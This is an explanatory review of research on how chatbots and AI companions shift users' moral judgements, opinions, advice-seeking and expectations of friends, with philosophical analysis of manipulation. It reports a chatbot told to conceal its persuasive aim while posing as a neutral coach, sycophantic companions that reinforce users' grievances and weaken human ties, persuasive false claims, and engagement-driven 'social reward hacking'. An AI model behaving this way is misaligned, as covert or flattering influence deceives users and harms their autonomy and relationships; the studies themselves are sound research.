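In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot instructions of this kind. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly, and in another, a teacher hit a sleeping student's hand with a ruler.

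After rating each act, participants spent five minutes talking to a chatbot. In four of the eight rounds, it discussed the act and tried to shift their judgement. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated it once more about two weeks later.

The persuasive chatbot had instructions to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and never reveal which way it was pushing. If someone had rated an act above 5, it raised points in the wrongdoer's favour, such as pressure from the situation or harm that could be undone. For ratings below 5, it asked about foreseeable harm and the people affected.

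| Conversation | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people who heard arguments in both directions. Among all 47 who returned, the arguments for leniency lowered ratings slightly more, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81. The changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing over the two weeks.

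The main weakness is that the starting rating determined which way the chatbot argued. It almost always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time (regression to the mean), so ratings could have moved the same way without any persuasion.

The team says it ruled out regression to the mean by separating the acts followed by a neutral chat into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below. Neither group's ratings drifted significantly over five minutes, so regression probably doesn't explain the immediate shift. But people could easily remember the number they had just given. Two weeks later, the high ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same.

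Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the comparison ratings were catching up, so the chatbot's advantage shrank. The overall comparison at two weeks did favour the persuasive chatbot (p = 0.043), but rises and falls in the neutral condition cancelled out in that comparison, which would hide any regression there. The evidence is therefore stronger for an immediate effect than for a lasting one.

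Discussion itself could also explain some of the shift. No participants discussed the acts with a neutral chatbot, and thinking about a manager's reasons for five minutes might soften a harsh judgement without any persuasion. Randomly choosing whether the chatbot argued for a higher or lower rating would have dealt with both problems, because some people who started at 7 would then have heard arguments for a 9.

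The claim that participants didn't notice is weaker still. It rests on their ratings of how likeable and convincing each chatbot was, which didn't differ significantly between the persuasive and neutral versions. But participants could realise that a chatbot was trying to influence them and still like it. A more direct test would ask them what they thought the chatbot was trying to do, or ask them to recall their first ratings. If someone moved from 7 to 5 but sincerely remembered their first rating as 5, they wouldn't have noticed the change.

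"Moral values" is also a broad term for what changed, because a person can judge one manager more leniently without caring less about fairness. Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The overall effect on those ratings was small and had disappeared two weeks later.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Much larger experiments on political opinions give a better idea of how long deliberate persuasion lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o.

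In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that their AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Among the people they reached again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

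The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with their sense that the other party had made things up (0.05).

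This suggests one way people can be misled without noticing, though through false information rather than hidden motives. It also suggests that a companion sympathising about a bad day would be less persuasive than these systems, because such a conversation contains few factual claims.

The AI also increased donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat. Professional fundraisers raised donations by only about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

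*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people donated similar amounts whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody, even though they rated AI advisers as more convincing and trustworthy than human ones. People's opinion of a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to whether it has changed what they do. The result may differ from Hackenburg and colleagues' because they instructed their AI to raise as much money as it could, while Maier and colleagues' chatbot acted as an adviser.

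### Four weekly conversations

Even if the effect of one conversation fades, the effects of several might accumulate. Talk2AI, a study of 770 Italian adults, is one of the few to examine this. Each participant had four weekly conversations with the same chatbot on the same subject: climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each one, they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

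*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants' convictions barely changed. Most people who were highly convinced after the first conversation were still highly convinced after the fourth. Participants reported more change in opinion from the conversations than their convictions showed, which is close to the opposite of unnoticed influence.

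However, the chatbots had no position to promote. According to *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), they were instructed to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and stay on the subject. Someone with well-founded views on climate change may have had little reason to revise them. The study also had no comparison group, and it first measured conviction after the first conversation, so it missed any change during that conversation.

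The results paper's title therefore goes too far in saying that chatbots can persuade "only" susceptible people. Trust in language models was the best predictor of whether participants reported a change of opinion. People who trust chatbots may be easier to persuade, or just more willing to credit a chatbot with changing their minds. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and those who found the conversations annoying or pointless were probably more likely to leave.

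### Does it help to be warm, or to know the user?

Companions are friendly and remember personal details, which might make them more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested both qualities on 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting aside money for risks. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. Then they talked to an assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated.

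The assistant used the same arguments with everyone but varied how it presented them. The warm style added greetings, praise and emojis. The tailored style explained the arguments with comparisons drawn from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Some participants got both styles and some got neither.

The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale. The version with both lowered confidence about as much as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a neutral tone may have seemed more competent, and that the personal comparisons made the answers longer without adding any arguments.

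None of this had a detectable effect on the decision itself. Across the four versions, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Everyone talked to an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have changed their minds anyway. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget later approved it, so the assistant probably caused much of the change.

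Using emojis in a discussion of flood risk is very different from months of friendly conversation, so this result is weak evidence of how an established companion's warmth affects users. It is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's agreement, rather than its warm style, made people surer that they were right in a dispute.

The evidence on whether using personal information makes persuasion more effective is broader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covered about 77,000 people. Tailoring arguments to their demographics or existing attitudes had only a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and its style of argument, according to *Tailored to you* by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026). Other studies had different results, including one by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's personality or politics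 were more persuasive than generic ones.

Yazan and colleagues think some studies have attributed effects to personalisation that have other causes. If every chatbot in an experiment has information about the user, the experiment can't show how much that information added to the chatbot's persuasiveness. On present evidence, having such information makes a chatbot slightly more persuasive at most, and chatbots can be persuasive without it.

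### Do people follow a chatbot's advice?

A chatbot can also affect someone's choices in a more ordinary way, when they ask it for advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

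By comparison, 59.5% of the control group said they had acted on GPT-4o's suggestions about hobbies. Personal advice therefore raised the rate by 16 percentage points. Giving the model the participant's personal information raised the rate for personal advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake. Even when software rated the advice as having serious consequences or being hard to reverse, more than 60% of people said they had followed it. But nobody checked what they did, and some may have counted things they had already planned, such as going to bed earlier. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that they weren't all carrying out existing plans.

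Receiving personal advice did not improve participants' well-being. Right after the conversation, their well-being was slightly lower than that of people who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had been thinking about a problem. By the follow-up, the two groups were the same. In both groups, people who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who didn't, possibly because people who are ready to make a change are more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

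Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed them before participants saw them. But the participants were a general sample and had one conversation each, so the results can't show how safe a chatbot's advice is for someone in a crisis who consults a companion every night.

People could also see this influence, because they knew the chatbot was advising them and chose to follow its advice. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, found changes that users would be less likely to notice. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. By the end, participants felt closer to the chatbot and were more willing to act on its advice. They were also more accepting of people who seek care and friendship from chatbots or share intimate details with them.

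The conversations were about relationships between people, so these changes in attitudes to AI look like a by-product. Kirk and colleagues' participants changed their beliefs about AI consciousness in a similar way. But Akbulut and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice. Personalisation again made little difference. People didn't feel closer to the chatbot when it remembered earlier conversations, and both personalised versions made people less willing to take advice on the first day.

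### Changes for the better

A chatbot's influence can also correct false beliefs. In an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which answered the specific reasons they gave. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that their belief fell by 20%, which would lower a rating of 80 out of 100 to 64. The reduction lasted at least two months.

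The effect doesn't seem to depend on any special respect for AI. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes a study in which people had a short conversation with ChatGPT about their false or unsupported political beliefs. Some knew it was ChatGPT, while others thought they were talking to a human expert or an ordinary person. All three groups became less certain of their beliefs, although Republicans' beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines didn't shift.

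A chatbot can have a helpful influence on people's plans as well as their beliefs. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026), 1,201 people concerned about the climate talked to a specialised chatbot or an ordinary one, searched the web, or did nothing. Only the specialised chatbot, which gave personalised answers, increased both people's knowledge of which actions matter and their intention to take them. However, it taught them no more than a web search did, and the study did not measure whether people acted on their intentions.

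In these cases, the chatbot either told people that they were wrong or gave them information they didn't have. A companion that mostly agrees with its user does neither, and is more likely to gradually reinforce a false belief. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so whether people end up better informed depends on what the chatbot tells them.

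### From one conversation to months of them

The best evidence comes from conversations of 5 to 20 minutes in which chatbots with a goal discussed subjects that people may not have thought much about. Someone's view of her own marriage is probably harder to shift than her view of a fictional flood barrier. An ordinary companion also has no fixed direction to push users in. It might encourage a user to change jobs on Monday and sympathise with her reasons for staying on Thursday, so the effects would partly cancel out.

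Trust could make a companion more persuasive than the chatbots in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers, and that a message can be unusually effective when it comes from someone the recipient knows. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that by the final round, chatbots that had been helpful so far won people over more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for those with a mixed record. A helpful record made no significant difference for human persuaders. The mixed record may explain part of the gap by putting people off. Still, people may scrutinize bad advice less when it comes from a companion that has given them good advice for six months.

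Frequency could matter even more. Suppose that each conversation moves a user's opinion by 1 point out of 100 in the same direction, and that 40% of a shift remains after a month, as in the 2025 political study. If shifts fade at a steady rate and add together, the total eventually levels off at:

total shift = shift per conversation ÷ (1 − share left by the next conversation)

If conversations are monthly, the total shift levels off at less than 2 points. If they are weekly, 81% of each shift remains by the next conversation, and the total levels off at about 5 points. If they are daily, 97% remains, and the total levels off at about 33 points. An effect too small to notice on any one day could therefore become large in someone who talks to a companion every night.

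These figures are an upper limit for influence of that size. Later conversations would probably add less than the first, especially if the chatbot repeated itself, and friends and events would also influence the user's opinion. The Talk2AI participants kept their positions for four weeks, but their chatbots weren't pushing them toward any particular view. A better test would have a chatbot push people toward one view every day for months, but that would be hard to justify for any belief that matters.

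## Do AI companions change what people expect from friends and family?

One hypothesis is that people who get effortless understanding from a chatbot begin to judge one another by a higher standard. A chatbot answers within seconds and usually takes the user's side, while a friend who hears about a bad day at work may be tired, glance at her phone or point out that the boss was partly right. After months of talking to the chatbot, the user may find the friend less understanding than before, even though she hasn't changed.

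Suppose a man would rate his sister's understanding of him at about 5 out of 7, and he expects a 4 from the people close to him. He enjoys talking to her on the phone. If a chatbot gets him used to a 6, the same calls start to disappoint him. He may still call her every Sunday, so a study that counted only his hours with other people would miss the change.

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, makes a broad version of this argument in her book *Artificial Intimacy*. Kane, DelViscio and colleagues report in *What happens when AI becomes your friend?* that she thinks people who spend more and more time with imitations of warmth and empathy risk forgetting what the human kind feels like.

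Others expect companions to make human contact easier, because a nervous person can practise on a chatbot first.

### What users say

Some users say their own expectations have risen. One person interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) said, "I find AI outperforms real friends", partly because they didn't need to consider the AI's preferences. The same person admitted turning to the AI whenever real friends were unsatisfying.

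*Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, describes an "ideal partner effect". Some of the women held offline partners to a higher standard or cared less about dating, and some worried about the AI's long-term effects on them. But the AI boyfriend also disappointed them by forgetting who they were and giving scripted answers, and some came to expect less of it. Its forgetting makes it a less obvious ideal, though better memory could change that.

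Higher expectations can also be good for people. A woman whose boyfriends have always belittled her is probably right to expect more. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Some developed unrealistic expectations of partners or lost interest in human intimacy. Others worked out what they wanted and felt confident enough to wait for someone who would treat them well.

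These interviews can't show how common either outcome is. They also rely on people's memories of what they expected before they met the AI.

### Expectations after one conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the hypothesis in five studies with 3,075 US adults in total. They first asked 228 people what kinds of support they would want when discussing a personal problem. People wanted emotional support, reassurance about their worth, and certainty more from someone close to them than from an AI. They wanted information from both about equally.

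In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. Both ran on GPT-4o, but the software removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. People rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making them feel valued (d = 0.73), which are the kinds of support people mostly want from each other. They did not rate it significantly higher for information.

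In the third study, 592 people named a friend, relative or partner they would normally ask for advice, then talked to one of the two chatbots. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them, though the effect was small (d = 0.18).

They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Even if their standards stayed the same, someone who feels finished with a subject may never raise it with her sister. Both effects were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than in the sample as a whole. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to have the conversation, which might have been easier than expected.

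### Three weeks of advice

In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that pointed out flaws in their reasoning, or no AI. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics that involved something possibly unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

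| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions (out of 7) | 5.51 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20) |
| Preference for close others over the AI as advisers | 0.37 points smaller (d = 0.19) |
| How much better people understood them than the AI did | 0.13 points compared with 0.56 (d = 0.25) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
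| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were still fairly satisfied with their social lives, though slightly less than those who used the neutral one. They saw other people as much as the neutral chatbot's users did, whereas some studies of established users have found reduced in-person contact.

Ibrahim and colleagues write that users became nearly as likely to seek advice from the sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. This narrower gap appeared early and lasted for all three weeks. The comparison between groups is evidence that sycophancy had an effect, but the size of the change since before the study is uncertain because the researchers first asked about AI chatbots in general and later about the particular chatbot each person was using.

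The finding about satisfaction needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers preregistered the measure only as exploratory. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for human advice differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The groups did not differ significantly in how understood people felt by others, how humble they were about their opinions or how superior they felt to the average person. The satisfaction result remained significant after a correction for comparing several groups (p = 0.022), but a study that measures many outcomes is more likely to find a small difference by chance.

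None of the main effects depended significantly on the strength of people's social networks, so the results don't support the theory that companions mainly harm people who have few friends.

### Why were people less satisfied?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that participants became less satisfied with their friends because friends no longer seemed much more understanding than the AI. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt that other people understood them noticeably better than the AI did. With the sycophantic chatbot, that gap almost disappeared. In a mediation analysis, the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. How well participants felt the AI understood them did not alone explain the difference.

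This is plausible, but the same result could appear even if nobody compared a friend with a chatbot. The lead is the score people gave their friends minus the score they gave the AI. People who feel understood by their friends will enjoy their company more, so a larger lead will go with higher satisfaction. The sycophantic chatbot shrinks the lead by raising the AI's score. Together, these effects can make the smaller lead seem to explain the drop in satisfaction even when it doesn't. The evidence that sycophancy lowered satisfaction is stronger than the evidence about why, because it comes from random assignment.

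In a further experiment with 1,099 people, the team tested whether sycophantic advice also turned people against the friends they were complaining about. After one conversation, those with a sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those with a neutral chatbot did, and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view, though the effect might be different after twelve conversations.

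People who used no AI were not asked about social satisfaction, because those questions were in the weekly surveys and this group filled in surveys only at the beginning and end. The difference between 5.51 and 5.70 therefore only compares the two chatbots. If the neutral chatbot made people happier with their social lives, the sycophantic one may have left them no worse off than having no chatbot. But the sycophantic chatbot's harm could be larger than the study suggests if the neutral one also lowered satisfaction.

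Evidence from other trials is mixed. Participants who gave up AI in Zhao and colleagues' trial seemed to enjoy company more, but so did participants who confided in AI in Chandra and colleagues' trial.

### People prefer the chatbot that agrees

In the last of the five studies, 500 people talked briefly with each of three unlabelled chatbots and chose one to continue with. Most of them (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they weren't more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

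Each conversation lasted only three turns, so these choices reflect first impressions. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt slightly less understood by a chatbot as the weeks passed. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people felt more understood over time, and the feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot. The results might differ because Ibrahim and colleagues' participants always asked for personal advice. If people do feel more understood with use, friends will eventually compare less favorably with chatbots than the three-turn conversations suggest.

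### Five days of talking about relationships

In their five-day study of conversations about relationships, Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants about seeking help from people. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user's life, and the third's had no personal information.

Every day, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or roughly 0.6 points between the first day and the last. It rose at a similar rate in all three groups, whose averages differed by only 0.06 points. Repeated use evidently mattered more than personalisation. (The published effect size of 0.19 is for each additional session, so it isn't comparable with effect sizes for whole trials.)

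Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert or a chatbot for personal advice. By the end, they were most comfortable asking the chatbot. In the group without personalisation, the chatbot scored about 0.6 points higher than friends on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for participants' earlier answers. The first survey, though, asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while the last asked about the one participants had just spent five days with.

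The questions about people stayed the same. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people for advice fell in the group without personalisation and the group whose chatbot had a memory, but not in the group whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire. They suggest that a questionnaire-based chatbot seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a friend, but they did not test this directly. At the end, the questionnaire group was significantly more comfortable than the group without personalisation with asking experts for advice (by 0.30 points), but the difference for friends (0.25 points) was not quite significant.

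The study also can't show that the chatbot caused the fall, because every participant used one. In one session, participants thought about a relationship that often drained their energy. Answering such questions for a few days might make someone less keen to confide in friends, even if the questions came from a magazine.

### Choosing AI again

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one next time. Across three studies, people expected another person to be more supportive than an AI (d = 0.43) but also more judgemental (d = 0.71). In two of the studies, participants chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation.

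Only participants who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in the future, including those who had wanted a person. The human partners were other participants whom they didn't know, so someone who now prefers AI to a stranger may still prefer a friend.

Shi and colleagues also analysed data from what appears to be Fang and colleagues' four-week ChatGPT trial. Participants' preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. A general drift towards AI over the month is therefore a less likely explanation. However, if people opened up by choice, they may already have been warming to the chatbot.

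These findings are about whom people turn to, which can change even if what they expect from friends and family stays the same. A man may start asking a chatbot about his marriage because it is available at midnight, and still think his brother gives better advice.

### Companions as practice

People can also use a companion to prepare for talking to other people. The best evidence is still the experiment by Dunn's team, in which preparing with AI made people more likely to have a difficult conversation. This shows that talking to a machine can lead to more contact with people, but the experiment didn't test whether AI works better than writing notes or rehearsing with a friend.

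Practising with a chatbot may be especially useful for people who find conversation hard. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about risks, cites work by Cha and colleagues on voice-based chatbots for autistic adolescents. The chatbots showed promise in helping the adolescents practise conversational skills they could later use with people.

Several of the companion users in Chen and Hiniker's study said they had benefited by learning to communicate better. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes companions as helping people through a difficult period while they build confidence. Nearly all the Replika users in that study said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed. But when one woman was asked to imagine a future partner who demanded that she give up Replika, she said, "I honestly don't know the answer".

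People with AI partners rarely seem to use them as deliberate practice for human relationships. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners and classified only 0.1% (one or two posts) as using AI for relationship practice. Only 1.1% explicitly described replacing human relationships. Neither figure is a good estimate of how common either is, since people who practise on a chatbot and then find a partner have little reason to post there.

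De Freitas notes that studies reporting benefits in other parts of users' lives rarely compare companions with other kinds of support. They also depend mostly on users' own accounts. A user may feel more socially skilled because conversations with the companion go well, while her friends notice no difference.

How much someone learns from rehearsing with a companion probably depends on how it behaves. If a woman practises asking her flatmate to pay the rent on time, and the chatbot playing the flatmate apologises immediately, she gets no practice at answering an excuse. Constant agreement would also give her an unrealistic idea of how her flatmate should respond. A companion that plays a stubborn flatmate would be less pleasant to talk to, but would prepare her better for the real conversation.

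## When does gradual influence count as harm?

Evidence that an AI companion has changed someone is not by itself evidence of harm, because friends, books and therapists change people too, often slowly and without anyone noticing. Someone whose friends laugh at her jokes, for example, may come to think of herself as funny (Leuenberger, *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*). *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people's preferences shift with age, circumstances and the tools they use, and argues that no system people interact with is neutral. Some institutions change preferences on purpose, as when a health campaign tries to make smokers want to quit.

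Researchers have listed the kinds of harm to look for. Mitchell and colleagues classify the long-term effects of chatbots as socio-affective (such as dependence), cognitive (such as losing a skill), epistemic (such as shifted opinions or goals) and clinical (such as worsening mental illness). *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* links eighteen traits of companions to harms such as reduced autonomy and poorer human relationships, though most of these links are hypotheses for others to test.

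The same paper counts a companion as harmful if its user, or anyone else, ends up worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is demanding. A companion that makes a lonely man happier than he would have been alone could still count as harmful if it discourages him from making friends, which a better one would not do.

It is also unclear whose standards determine whether a user is worse off, because the companion may have changed the user's own. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of socioaffective alignment. Developers usually treat a user's goals as fixed and design the AI system to serve them. In a long relationship with a companion, both the user's goals and her sense of how well the companion serves them change.

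### Three users

In the first of three invented cases, a shy man has moved to a new town and talks to an AI companion every evening. He mentions that he used to play chess, and over several weeks the companion encourages him to try the local club. He starts going on Tuesdays, and by spring he thinks of himself as someone who goes out.

A woman is angry with her sister, who left their father's care to her. Most nights she tells an AI companion about it, and it agrees that her sister is selfish. After four months, she has stopped answering her sister's calls.

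An 84-year-old widow can't leave her flat without help. She chats with an AI companion for much of the day and is content with it. She used to ask her niece and a neighbour to visit, but now she rarely does.

### Does the influence bypass the person's judgement?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments and leaves people endorsing their new beliefs. They disagree about how to distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes three main accounts of manipulation: it bypasses reason, for instance by staying hidden; it tricks people into a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention; or it puts pressure on them that falls short of coercion. None of these accounts covers every case. Nagging isn't hidden, yet many people would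 call it manipulative, while dressing up for a job interview is a non-rational influence that hardly anyone minds.

The shy man's companion points out that he misses chess, which is a reason he can weigh. If it asked him every night, or said it would be disappointed in him, it would be pressuring him, even if he was later glad he went. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which someone manipulates a friend into not going back to an abusive partner. The manipulation may be right on balance, but it would still have been better to help her without it.

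The angry woman's companion puts no pressure on her and may never say anything it could know to be false. The trickery account fits her case better. The companion keeps her attention on her sister's worst moments, and she mistakes its agreement for a judgement.

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) offers a more precise test, calling an influence covert if it can explain someone's commitment only as long as she doesn't know about it. If the woman learned that the companion would have agreed with almost any complaint, its agreement could no longer be her reason for cutting her sister off. She would have to find another reason or reconsider. The companion's influence on the shy man isn't covert, because he could learn exactly how it got him to the club and still want to go.

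But knowing about an influence isn't always enough to escape it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) holds that people can be manipulated even when they understand how the manipulation works. The widow might know that her companion's plea for her to stay is one of the tactics some apps use when users say goodbye, and stay anyway. Without such tactics, her chats need not bypass her judgement.

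A chatbot presumably has no plan to turn a user against her sister, so some philosophers would say it can't manipulate her. The encyclopedia describes an alternative from Michael Klenk, who defines manipulation as influencing people without regard for whether the method shows them good reasons. By that definition, careless influence can count as manipulation even without a plan.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe a related problem they call social reward hacking, in which an AI system uses social cues to shape what people want or believe in ways that serve a short-term target, such as longer chats or higher ratings, at the expense of users' long-term well-being. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because the effects are then hard to spot. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but the woman loses touch with her sister whether or not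 anyone intended it.

### Would the person endorse the change?

People have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these meta-preferences, and argues that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. This suggests asking whether someone would approve of a change in her preferences, and of how it happened, if she thought about it carefully.

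The shy man would probably approve, since he wanted friends all along. The trouble is that the angry woman would approve too. If a friend asked her today, she would say the companion had helped her see her sister clearly.

Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. The woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. If autonomy means following the preferences one endorses on reflection, she should suppress her reluctance and wash up. Friedman thinks this may be backwards, because the woman's upbringing produced her wish to obey. The angry woman could be in a similar position. She sometimes feels like ringing her sister, but the companion has described her silence as a healthy boundary, so she treats the urge as weakness.

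Asking what her earlier self would have thought doesn't settle whether she was harmed. A year ago she would have been appalled to learn that she would stop speaking to her sister, but the shy man might once have been appalled at the thought of joining a club. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that some changes in values leave people no better informed or more rational than before, so neither the earlier self nor the later one has an obvious claim to be right. Sharma and colleagues' idea of value judgements that don't reflect a user's own values has the same difficulty, since after months of conversation it may be unclear which values are her own.

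Colburn therefore requires independence as well as endorsement, so no covert influence should explain what the angry woman concludes when she reflects. Kanwal and Tran also want more than endorsement. They think changes in someone's values should have a sound basis in evidence, and that limits should protect people from manipulation. The woman's view has a weak basis in evidence, because everything the companion knows about her sister came from her.

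Parents and friends also shape people's standards, so nobody reflects free of all influence. It is more practical to ask whether she would still hold her view without the companion's support. To find out, she could spend a month without the companion or talk to a cousin who knows both sisters. If she soon gave up the view, it had probably depended on the companion. A view she kept might still be wrong, but it would no longer depend on the companion.

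The widow's contentment raises a different problem, because it may rest on adaptive preferences. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes these as preferences that people form in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling back their desires to what they can have. The standard example is the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The widow may be doing the same if she has told herself that visitors are tiresome.

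Colburn contrasts the fox with someone who knows her options have shrunk and deliberately learns to enjoy the ones she has left. Philosophers call this character planning. The fox couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew why he believed it. A widow who says she can't get out and has made the best of it knows why she is content. Breakey notes that few writers dismiss adaptive preferences altogether, and telling the widow that her happiness doesn't count would be insulting.

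Offering her a lift to a lunch club would probably reveal more than asking what she prefers. If she is delighted, she had given up hope of company but still wanted it. If she goes twice and decides she prefers her flat, there is less reason to doubt her.

### Does it crowd out something better, and can it be undone?

Someone can endorse a change and still lose something by it. Symons and Sanwoolu (2025), in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, imagine a future in which personalised chatbots have ended loneliness, public health has improved, and people prefer chatbots to one another. They argue that something would still be missing, because close relationships involve obligations to particular people. A friend who spends her Saturday helping someone move house gives up whatever else she could have done that day, whereas a chatbot can attend to thousands of people at once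 without giving up anything.

This suggests that human friendship has a value chatbots can't supply, but a user loses that value only if the chatbot takes a friend's place. The shy man's companion helped him find people to play chess with. But the angry woman and her sister have lost their relationship, even though the sister never used the app.

Whether the companion harmed the widow depends on what happened outside her conversations with it. If her niece came every week until the widow said there was no need, the companion probably displaced something valuable. If the visits had already stopped, it may have displaced only time spent watching television. Sahandi and Banks cite research suggesting that companions are highly useful to isolated people, and that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact, particularly among those with little support from others. The widow may well belong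 to both groups.

Being able to stop using a companion is different from being able to undo its effects. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* discusses why stopping can be hard. A companion can persist indefinitely, and some Replika users describe guilt at the thought of abandoning theirs. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues are also concerned about lasting effects, such as a reduced ability to handle compromise and conflict.

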